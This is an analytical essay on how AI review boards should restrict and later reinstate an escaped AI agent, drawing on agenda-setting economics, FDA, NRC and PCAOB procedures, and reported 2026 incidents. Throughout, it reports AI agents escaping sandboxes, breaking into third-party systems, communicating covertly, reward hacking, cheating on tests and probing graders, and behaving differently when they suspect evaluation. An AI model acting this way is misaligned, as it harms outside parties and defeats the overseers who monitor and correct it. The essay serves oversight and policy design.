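Engineers who have studied possible repairs can warn a board that a plan is weak, but the board may still feel it has to accept the plan. Suppose the developer of the escaped agent offers a repair that makes the agent safer than it was but less safe than the board would like. A board with only a veto must choose between this repair and keeping the agent offline, and a long shutdown hurts everyone who depends on the agent. Political scientists and economists have modelled similar choices in local referendums, legislatures and firms. Their models suggest that a veto obtains less than one might expect, and that directing the fix is better only if the board can predict the fix's effects fairly accurately.

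### The advantage of making the proposal

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses votes on local public spending. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget that voters can accept or reject but not change. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level fixed by law, such as last year's budget or zero. The official wants to spend as much as possible and knows how people will vote.

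Suppose most voters would like to spend $10 million on schools, but would rather spend $14 million than have no schools. If schools get nothing when the official's proposal fails, the official can ask for $14 million and get it. Voters can't propose $10 million instead, because only the official can put a figure on the ballot.

The worse the fall-back, the more the official can ask for. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve. If it is bad enough, they will approve one so expensive that every voter would have preferred something cheaper. In votes on school funding, voters can even be better off when the official may raise some tax without asking them, because the schools then stay open after a "no" vote and the official has less to threaten them with.

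An AI developer that writes its own repair plan is in the official's position, except that the official wants to spend more than the voters would like, while the developer wants to do less than the board would like. The board is in the voters' position, and if it rejects the plan, it falls back on the restriction. Google's auction in the Shopping case arguably fits this pattern.

The 1978 paper is theoretical and only proposes a test of its model, using Oregon school districts whose fall-back budgets depended on a figure from 1916. Other things being equal, districts with a low figure should spend more, because their voters have more to fear from a rejection. The model also covers only a single vote, whereas a review board can usually reject a plan and wait for another.

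### A worked example

In a simple model, each possible repair to the escaped agent has a number, and a higher number means a safer but less useful agent. The board wants an 8 because it thinks that beyond that point, the loss of usefulness to users would outweigh the added safety. The developer wants a 3. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual repair and the one it wants, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss.

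Keeping the agent offline also hurts both sides. The board finds it as bad as a repair of 5, which is three steps from 8, for a loss of 9. The developer finds it as bad as a repair of 9, which is six steps from 3, for a loss of 36.

If the board can only accept or reject, the developer will offer a 5, because the board would refuse anything lower and the developer has no reason to go higher. The board then loses 9, the same as if it had kept the agent offline, so the developer gets the whole benefit of the repair.

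A directing board would order an 8 but might not get one. If its repairs are right on average, with a standard deviation of *s*, its average loss is *s* squared. If *s* is 2, it loses 4 on average and does better than a board with only a veto. If *s* is 4, it loses 16 on average and would have done better to leave the agent offline. It breaks even when *s* is 3.

A board that could commit in advance to accepting nothing below 8 would get an 8, because the developer would lose 25 by complying and 36 by staying offline.

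| Arrangement | Repair | Board's loss | Developer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stays offline | None | 9 | 36 |
| The board can only accept or reject | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| The board directs the fix | 8 on average | *s* squared | 25 plus *s* squared |
| The board commits to accept nothing below 8 | 8 | 0 | 25 |

The committed board does best, and it needs to know what result it wants but not how to produce it. It can still ask for too much. A repair of 10 would cost the developer 49, so the developer would rather leave the agent offline. Officials may have asked for too much in the Fable 5 case, when they reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass.

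### Why the commitment is hard to keep

If the board announces that it will accept nothing below 8 and the developer offers 5.5 anyway, the board loses 6.25 by accepting and 9 by refusing. It would therefore rather accept, despite its announcement, and the developer can work this out before making the offer. Customers who want the agent back will also ask why the board is rejecting a repair that is clearly better than nothing.

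A board that expects to review many developers has a better reason to refuse. If it accepts an offer of 5.5 today, the next developer will not offer 8. The Federal Reserve held out against Wells Fargo for years, but the bank stayed open, so the wait harmed the public much less than a complete shutdown would have.

A charter could make the commitment more believable by requiring the board to publish its conditions at the start and get another body's consent before relaxing them. But if the investigation later shows that a 6 would be safe enough, a rigid charter keeps a useful product offline for no good reason.

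It helps the board if the developer doesn't know how little the board would settle for. Suppose the developer thinks the board is equally likely to accept a 5 or to insist on at least a 6, and that a rejection would be final. If it offers 5, it loses 4 half the time and 36 the other half, an average of 20. If it offers 6, it loses 9 for certain, so it offers 6. A board should therefore publish the result it wants but not the least it would accept. This secrecy works less well if the developer can resubmit at once, because it can start with a 5 and work upwards. A waiting period after each rejected plan would discourage that.

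All of this assumes that the board can tell an 8 from a 5. If a developer can adjust a cheap repair until it passes the board's tests, a board that commits to accepting nothing below 8 gets only a repair that looks like an 8.

### Improving the board's alternatives

A board can also get a better offer by having a better alternative when it refuses, such as a graduated restriction. Suppose it can cut off the agent's internet access but keep the agent running for existing customers, and considers this as good as a repair of 6. It will then refuse a repair of 5, so the developer has to offer a 6.

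But a milder restriction also puts less pressure on the developer. If the developer finds the new restriction only as bad as a repair of 7, it loses 16 by leaving things as they are and will no longer agree to a repair of 8, so a committed board could get at most a 7. A mild restriction therefore helps a board that is likely to give in, but a board that can hold out may get more from a full shutdown.

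The power to direct a fix can improve the board's position even if the board never uses it. Suppose the board's own repairs would have a standard deviation of 2, and the board lets the developer propose first. The board can reject any plan that would leave it worse off than directing the repair itself, meaning any plan below 6. The developer will therefore offer a 6, which leaves the board as well off as if it had directed the repair and gives the developer a loss of 9, compared with an average loss of 29 from a directed repair.

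This supports letting the board direct fixes as a last resort, but only if it would be fairly good at directing them. If the board's standard deviation is above 3, it would rather keep the agent offline than carry out its own order, and the developer, knowing this, goes back to offering a 5.

### Who finds out about the fault

So far *s* has been a fixed number. In practice, a board's knowledge depends partly on what the developer discovers and reports, and the board's powers can affect both.

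*Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel, 1987) compares two ways for a legislature to handle bills from its committees. Under an open rule, the full chamber can amend a bill. Under a closed rule, it can only accept or reject it. A committee can study how a policy would work in practice, but this takes effort, and under an open rule the chamber may use the findings to pass something the committee dislikes. The committee then has less reason to do the research or to report it fully. The paper concludes that restrictive rules can encourage committees to gather information and lead to better-informed policies that benefit both sides. A chamber may therefore limit its own power to amend because doing so serves its interests.

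A review board's power to amend a developer's plan resembles an open rule. Suppose the developer suspects that the agent could also escape through files that staff copy between machines. If it investigates and reports what it finds to a board that can direct fixes, the board may order it to retrain the agent, even though the developer would rather scan the files. The developer might therefore decide not to investigate. If the board could only rule on the plan, the developer could investigate, add the scanner to its plan and expect the board to judge the plan as submitted.

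The comparison is imperfect, though, because a board that only rules on restrictions might respond to the same news by keeping the agent offline longer, so the developer could have a reason to stay quiet under either arrangement. A board that can demand logs and order tests also depends less on what the developer volunteers.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) studies a related problem between managers and subordinates. It distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and depends on who has the information. A manager who has no time to study the options will usually approve whatever a well-informed subordinate recommends, so the subordinate has the real authority. A manager who knows more will overrule the subordinate more often, but the subordinate then makes less effort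 to find good options, because the manager may discard them.

A directing board with four part-time members might therefore order little except what the developer had suggested. If it hired 50 engineers, it would start directing fixes itself, but the developer might then put in less effort. For example, if the developer's researchers expect the board to overrule half of their proposals, spending two months looking for a repair that keeps the agent useful is worth only about half as much to them.

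This effect is probably small for work that brings a product back online, because a developer that is losing money every day already has a strong motive to do it. It is likely larger for slow research into why the agent looked for a way out. Aghion and Tirole list urgent decisions among the things that increase a subordinate's real authority, and after an escape, most decisions will be urgent. A board could preserve most of the developer's initiative if its engineers tested results and questioned plans but it rarely overruled a workable plan.

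### Faults with known repairs

Whether a board's *s* would be above or below 3 depends mainly on the kind of fault. If a developer leaks a password, it should cancel the password, issue a new one and check whether anyone used the old one. Any competent security engineer would recommend this and could predict the result, so a board could order the repair with little risk of error.

Other faults have no established fix, and one incident can involve both kinds. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational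 security and two problems in the models. One was motivated reasoning, a tendency to explain away evidence that contradicts what the model already believes. The other was a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* lists several repairs that Anthropic made or began after the security failure, such as blocking outbound traffic by default on its computing clusters, checking identities more strictly on internal services and reducing the number of accounts with access to model weights. These repairs are familiar, so a board with the power to direct fixes could have specified much of the list itself.

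A board would have had more trouble with the models' behaviour. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes an incident in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke the machine it was supposed to attack, which made its task impossible. It tried and failed eight times to leave the task. It then found another organisation's machine, mistook it for part of the exercise and broke in. It considered that the target might belong to an unrelated third party in only 1% of its reasoning passages. A board could have ordered the developer to isolate the network, add a way to abandon impossible tasks, or train the model to doubt its assumptions. All three seem sensible, but the effect of the training is by far the hardest to predict.

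### Training a model to behave differently

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends, "often generalizes poorly". At Anthropic, where Lindsey works, efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens. The researchers used fictional situations in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to reach its goals. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved in 22% of cases. The researchers tried the obvious repair, training it on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in very similar situations. They then tried other training sets, measuring their size in tokens (short pieces of text).

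| Training examples | Approximate size | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar situations, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar situations, with good behaviour and the reasons for it | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | About 1% |
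| The same kind of advice, without a final rewriting step | Not stated | 19% |

In the rewriting step, Claude revised each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The researchers discovered how much this step mattered by leaving it out. If a board had ordered Anthropic to "train the model on examples of good behaviour", Anthropic could have obeyed and got a result anywhere between 19% and 1%. To get the better result, the board would have had to specify details that Anthropic's own researchers learned by trial and error.

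The test scores could also have misled the board. Training on situations like those in the test lowered the score but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate, broader audits. Training on advice to users, which was very different from the test, improved the model's results on both. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on the test makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

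The worked example assumed that a directing board gets an 8 on average. But if training works less well where the board doesn't test it, the board will tend to get less than it ordered. When the average result falls short by *b*, the board's average loss is *b* squared plus *s* squared. If the shortfall is 2, direction beats a veto only when *s* is below about 2.2, and if the shortfall is 3, direction cannot beat a veto.

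Retraining can also cause new faults in a model, a risk that disconnecting a test machine does not carry. In an interview summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, Owain Evans, director of the research group TruthfulAI, explains that training a well-behaved model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. A board would not deliberately order such training, but a developer carrying out the board's order to retrain a model might include flawed examples by mistake.

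There is also evidence that AI models are becoming easier to fix. The German-language article *Alignment sofort automatisiert* describes a system in which Claude searched the research literature, proposed training methods, tried them and kept the ones that worked. The system improved the scores for all ten kinds of misbehaviour that Anthropic studied, without reducing the models' general abilities. But each improvement was measured on a benchmark for that fault, so the result does not rule out the problem that Kutasov and colleagues found.

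Some researchers, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, argue that developers don't need to predict a repair's effects well, because they can try it, observe the result and try again (Transformer, *No, alignment isn't solved*). A directing board could also work by trial and error, but a developer can run many experiments in the time a board needs to draft, issue and review one order. The developer would therefore reduce its error faster than the board would.

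### When the developer is uncertain too

Developers often do not understand these faults either. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for its four incidents. It found that the biased reasoning had decreased in later models and hypothesized, with some supporting evidence, that changes in training were responsible. Its audits before release had not revealed that its models might behave so badly.

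Anthropic still had ways to investigate that few boards could match. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), it froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month in April 2026 and found faults in more than 10% of them. Some allowed reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. Anthropic then deliberately trained a model in 80 environments that allowed reward hacking. In simulations, that model tried to escape from its sandbox, attack outside systems and avoid monitoring. It had not behaved this badly before the training. The experiment is good evidence that reward hacking can cause such behaviour, though Anthropic does not think it is the only cause.

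Developers also struggle to measure whether a repair has worked. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that nobody can test a model in every situation, so developers rely on substitutes such as fixed tests, monitoring of real use and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested. OpenAI expected models to behave better when they detected a test, but those that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI also warns that evidence good enough for one generation of models may not be enough for the next. A board that ordered a repair because it had worked on last year's model could therefore be wrong even if it had perfect information about that model.

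The worked example changes if the developer is uncertain how its repairs will turn out. Suppose its repairs have a standard deviation of 2 and the board's have a standard deviation of 4. A directing board would lose 16 on average. A board with only a veto would still lose 9, but the developer would have to aim for about 5.8 instead of 5 to compensate the board for the risk that the repair turned out badly. A board that committed itself to accept only plans aimed at 8 would lose 4. It would do better than the directing board only because the better-informed side would do the engineering. If even the developer's standard deviation were above 3, no plan from either side would be good enough to replace the restriction.

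A board can reduce its loss further by keeping the agent offline until the finished repair reaches an 8. The developer then loses time through its own mistakes, which gives it a reason to investigate the fault properly before proposing a repair.

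## What proof should lift a restriction?

A board that keeps the agent offline until the repair reaches an 8 needs a way to tell when it has. Whether the board directs the repair or only rules on the restriction, it needs verification, which means checking a fix separately from the developer's claim that it works. Someone has to set the test, someone has to run it, and the board has to decide how strongly a pass indicates that the fix works.

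American regulators of medicines, nuclear power and auditing have been deciding when to lift restrictions for decades. Their procedures differ in what proof they require and in what happens if the regulator is not satisfied.

### Clinical holds on drug trials

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a drug trial with an order called a clinical hold. Section 312.42 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out the procedure:

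1. Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the FDA first tries to settle the problem with the sponsor, the company or researcher responsible for the trial.
2. If that fails, it orders the hold, by telephone if necessary, and briefly explains why. The sponsor must stop enrolling patients and usually has to take existing patients off the drug.
3. The FDA sends a written explanation within 30 days.
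4. The sponsor asks for the hold to end and submits a complete response to the deficiencies in the order.
5. Within 30 days of receiving that response, the FDA lifts or maintains the hold and gives its reasons.

A sponsor can normally begin a new trial 30 days after applying if it hears nothing from the FDA. But once the FDA has found a fault and imposed a hold, the hold continues even if the agency misses its deadline.

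The second 30-day limit applies only to the FDA's reply, so a hold can last much longer. In September 2020 AstraZeneca paused its COVID-19 vaccine trials worldwide after a participant in Britain developed a neurological illness. Reviewing the same illness, British regulators let the British trial resume after six days, while the FDA took nearly seven weeks to let the American trial restart. Even a clear procedure leaves a lot to the regulator's judgement.

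An AI board could copy most of this, but with shorter deadlines. The Fable 5 shutdown lasted 18 days, so under a 30-day rule it could have ended before an official had to tell Anthropic in writing what was wrong. The FDA also relies heavily on data from the sponsor. That works fairly well when a toxicity study is missing, but less well when the developer's logs may not have recorded the fault.

### The restart of Davis-Besse

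The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sends its own inspectors. Its staff drafted an order to close Davis-Besse, a nuclear power station in Ohio, for inspection by the end of 2001, but accepted the operator's proposal to keep it running until February 2002. After the operator shut it down for refuelling that month, workers found that acid from leaking coolant had eaten a pineapple-sized hole in the reactor vessel's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

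In March 2002 the NRC barred the plant from restarting without its approval, and in April it set up a special oversight panel. In August the panel issued a restart checklist covering the causes of the damage, the condition of other safety equipment, the plant's maintenance and inspection programmes, its management, and its readiness to operate. The company did the work, and NRC inspectors checked it item by item. The NRC approved the restart on March 8, 2004, about two years after the shutdown, and ordered the company to have outside experts assess the plant every year for five years.

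To fix the hole, the company bought a new lid from an unfinished plant in Michigan. But the wider review also found a problem unrelated to the lid, which was that debris could have disabled emergency cooling equipment in an accident. The company concluded that its managers had put production ahead of safety. If a board had asked only for proof of a sound lid, it would have let the plant restart with defective emergency cooling and managers who had the same priorities.

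Even so, a 2010 inspection found new cracks in the nozzles that pass through the replacement lid, and the company fitted another lid the following year. This time inspectors caught the cracks before they led to another large hole.

### Audit firms and the 12-month deadline

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American public companies, uses the threat of embarrassment to get audit firms to fix their quality controls, such as how they train and supervise staff. It publishes what its inspectors find wrong with particular audits but initially withholds their criticisms of a firm's quality controls. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the firm has 12 months to address those criticisms to the PCAOB's satisfaction. If it fails, the PCAOB publishes them, although the firm can first ask the Securities and Exchange Commission to review the decision.

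The firm chooses its own remedy and submits evidence that it worked. PCAOB staff consider whether the firm changed anything, whether the change addresses the criticism, and whether it is well designed, in use and effective. The PCAOB warns that a favourable decision does not mean the firm has cured the defect completely or permanently.

In October 2011 the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, published criticisms of Deloitte from a report dated May 2008 because the firm had not adequately addressed them within 12 months. It was the first time one of the four largest audit firms had failed to do so. Deloitte's deadline had passed in May 2009, but the regulator had no 12-month limit of its own, and the public waited more than two further years to learn that the firm had missed it.

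| Procedure | Who lists the faults | Who supplies the proof | Who checks it | Time limit | If the proof falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical hold | The FDA | The sponsor | FDA reviewers | 30 days for the FDA to answer a complete response | The trial stays stopped |
| Davis-Besse | The NRC's panel, drawing partly on the company's studies | The company | NRC inspectors at the plant | None | The plant stays shut |
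| Audit firms | PCAOB inspectors | The firm | PCAOB staff, then the PCAOB's board | 12 months for the firm to act | The criticisms become public |

Audit firms keep working throughout, so publicity is a weaker threat than a shutdown. Publicity would also be risky for some AI faults, because a detailed account of an unfixed security hole would help attackers.

### OpenAI's narrow repair in July

After the July 4 server crash, OpenAI's security team blocked a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). By July 8, soon after testing resumed, the agents had regained internet access.

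The team had repaired the fault it knew about, but its leaders did not know about the agents' message board, and nobody had addressed why the agents were looking for a way out. OpenAI later found that the models had increasingly cheated on tasks during training and rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

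If a board had asked OpenAI only to prove that the known weakness was fixed, OpenAI could probably have done so and resumed the same day. A checklist like the one for Davis-Besse would also have required OpenAI to explain why the agents broke out and what else they had been doing.

### Replaying past failures

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a more thorough procedure that OpenAI used for another model, which could work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model repeatedly got around restrictions, and once it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to post a result on a public website.

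OpenAI paused access, turned the failures it had seen into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

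Replaying past failures is a good minimum test, but a pass is limited evidence. OpenAI acknowledges that a replay does not always reproduce the original misbehaviour, partly because models act somewhat randomly. OpenAI also graded its own misses, and an outside board might have graded one of the "low-severity" cases differently. In that case, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, if the command had not timed out.

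A replay can also test one part of a safeguard and miss another. OpenAI replayed the July attack with its expanded monitoring and got an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In a real escape in September, a model being trained reached the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But the automatic shut-off did not trigger, and staff took two and a half hours from the alert to stop the run, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports. The replay had correctly shown that the monitors would notice an escape, but it had not tested how quickly the run would be stopped.

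OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) says that staff who receive a highest-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Either the September alert had a lower priority or staff did not follow the rule. A board would want to know which before it relied on the rule again.

### How the August and September pauses ended

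After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also halted much of its research computing and then cleared each kind of work separately. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 18 its largest planned training run was still on hold while smaller runs supplied evidence about the models' behaviour, but the company gave no threshold for starting it. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI announced it had restarted its largest run on August 28. Without a threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence had improved enough in those ten days or OpenAI had become less cautious.

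OpenAI stated a clearer condition in September. It paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Closing the gap is an outcome, but red-teaming is an activity, so OpenAI could have met that requirement whatever the testers found.

The red-teaming was the more useful half. Teams of AI agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still had limited internet access after the July repairs, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. They also escaped from the virtual machines meant to contain them and found a hidden way to communicate, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed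 training on October 1 without live internet access.

This was much better than the July restart, because OpenAI looked for faults beyond the one that had caused the pause. But OpenAI itself set the condition, ran the test and decided that it had passed. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) does not mention a final round of attacks that failed after the repairs, which is the evidence a board would most want. The outside review by METR and Redwood Research ended on August 11, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, so it could not have checked the October restart.

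### How much a clean run shows

Suppose outside testers run the repaired agent 10,000 times and it never escapes. If the runs are independent and resemble real use, the board can be about 95% confident that the agent escapes in fewer than 3 runs in 10,000. That may not be enough to lift the restriction, because if customers set the agent a million tasks a day, it could still escape up to 300 times a day.

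An agent that nobody has repaired can also pass a short test. If it escapes in 0.3% of runs, it has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without an escape. If the developer takes that test ten times, making only trivial changes in between, the chance of at least one clean result is about 40%. A board should therefore count every attempt and ask for a longer test after each failure.

These figures are valid only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is often the weakest assumption with AI.

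### Training for the test

A developer can raise the agent's score without making it much safer. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on cases like those in a test can improve its score on that test without improving the results of separate audits. A board that set only that test might lift the restriction too early. This can happen even if the developer doesn't intend to cheat. It may try twenty versions of a repair and keep the one with the best score, which will be partly due to how well that version happens to suit the test. Similarly, the 99% figure that Anthropic reported for Fable 5's new classifier applied to one known technique.

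Models also cheat without being told to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five models hacking exercises with clear rules, and all five broke them in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and these are minimums because the monitor may have missed some cases. The models searched the internet for answers, attacked systems outside the exercise and probed the software that graded them. Questioning them afterwards did not help much, because they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. A model that probes the grading software in a hacking exercise might do the same when a board tests whether it can escape.

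### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave well because it suspects someone is testing it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to be the most aware of their situation among its recent models.

A model that notices it is being tested does not always act differently. Anthropic examined the internals of Mythos 5.2 during audits and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse. Either is possible, since OpenAI found that some models respected warnings more often in real use than in tests.

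Redwood Research argues that if a model often notices audits and can hide its faults when it does, we should not expect an audit to catch even severe misalignment. It suggests measuring how well models can hide their faults, and trusting a passed audit less as they get better at it. This seems right, but a model that hides its faults well might also hide that ability when it is measured.

Failures are much easier to interpret. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during one of AISI's hacking tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important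 evidence even when the model seems to think the situation is a simulation. A developer that dismisses four suspicious runs because "the agent knew it was a test" should therefore have to prove that the agent knew.

Developers do sometimes act on a failure. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi quotes Wall Street Journal reporting that OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it was honest about its own actions and asked permission.

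### What an inflated score costs

In the worked example, a board that commits to accepting no repair below 8 gets an 8 and loses nothing. But the board sees only a score. If the score overstates the agent's safety by *g*, a repair that scores 8 has a true safety of 8 minus *g*, and the board loses *g* squared.

| Overstatement (*g*) | Real repair when the score is 8 | Board's loss |
|---|---|---|
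| 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 3 | 25 |

When *g* is 3, a board that sets an outcome condition loses as much as it would by keeping the agent offline, and when *g* is higher, it would do better to refuse to lift the restriction. A board that directs repairs loses 4 if its repairs are right on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The outcome condition is therefore better only when *g* is below 2, assuming the directing board does not rely on the same misleading score.

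An overstatement does little harm if the board knows its size. If every score were 2 too high, the board could demand a 10 and get a real 8, which the developer would still prefer to staying offline. If the overstatement *g* averages 2 but has a standard deviation of 1, demanding a 10 removes the average error and leaves a loss of 1. So even a rough measurement of *g* helps the board a good deal.

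The developer can also influence *g*. It wants a 3, so its ideal repair would score an 8 but actually be a 3, giving the board a loss of 25. Publishing the exact test makes such a repair easier to find.

### Hidden and varied tests

The board can publish the result it wants and keep the specific tests secret. For the escaped agent, it might announce that testers will look for any route out, including files and messages to other agents, and give the developer some practice tests. It would then judge the repair on tests the developer has never seen, and replace those tests after each attempt. If the agent does much better on the practice tests than on the hidden ones, the board can use the gap to roughly estimate how much the developer has trained for the practice tests.

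Keeping a test secret could be unfair to a developer that fails because the test was badly designed. The board could disclose the test after its ruling, since the test would not be used again, and let an appeal body examine it.

Hidden tests are less effective against a model that recognises tests in general. To assess such a model, testers need realistic settings, records of real use and access to the model's internals. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need internal access to detect awareness of testing that the model does not put into words. This access also lets them alter the model's internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes. A developer that wants a restriction lifted has a good reason to grant such access, so a board may get more of it than evaluators usually do.

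### Lifting the restriction in stages

A board can also lift the restriction in stages and learn from real use. The agent could first work for the developer's own staff without internet access, then for a few hundred customers, and then for everyone. At each stage, the board would set the evidence needed for the next. The Commerce Department did something similar when it let selected institutions use Mythos 5 before it released Fable 5. The Federal Reserve required a second outside review of Wells Fargo after the bank's changes had become part of its normal business.

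OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also writes safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. A safety case can show exactly what an incident has disproved. In its September case, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. When the first assumption failed, OpenAI knew which argument to rebuild.

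Lifting a restriction in stages works badly for rare faults, because a small group of users may never trigger them. It also doesn't help if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), since nobody can then take them back. A board should ask for much stronger proof before allowing a developer to publish weights.

### Reinstatement

Lifting a restriction is less risky if the board can quickly reimpose it. The board should therefore decide in advance what would trigger that, such as one confirmed escape or an alert that nobody can explain within an hour. The letter lifting controls on Fable 5 reserved the right to reimpose them but gave no criteria.

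The developer also has to be able to stop the agent in practice. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a central system that OpenAI introduced in November. It can cut off a research job's access to a model within 35 seconds of an order, and it refuses all requests if the system itself fails. A board could require and observe a drill before it lifts a restriction. Given what happened in September, it should time how quickly the staff respond as well as how quickly the software does.

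Automatic reinstatement might discourage a developer from reporting an escape. The board could reduce this problem by imposing a short, mild restriction for faults the developer reports itself and a longer one for faults others discover.

### Expiry dates

Proof that a repair works also goes out of date. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel on AI concluded that the end of the July incident is no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems. Monitoring may also become less reliable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A board that released the agent because monitors caught every staged escape should not assume that the same monitors would catch an escape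 by the agent's successor.

Permission could lapse after, say, six months, or as soon as the developer retrains the agent or gives it new tools. The developer would repeat the most important tests, and the board would renew the permission if the results were no worse. Small updates would need an exemption, or the developer might delay security patches to avoid another review.

Restrictions also need renewal dates, but they should not lapse automatically. If the board replies late, the agent should stay offline, as with a clinical hold. The board could have to renew the restriction every 60 days and explain what proof is still missing. OpenAI's current ban on internet access during training has no renewal date. According to Engadget, it will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and OpenAI has not explained what those safeguards would be.
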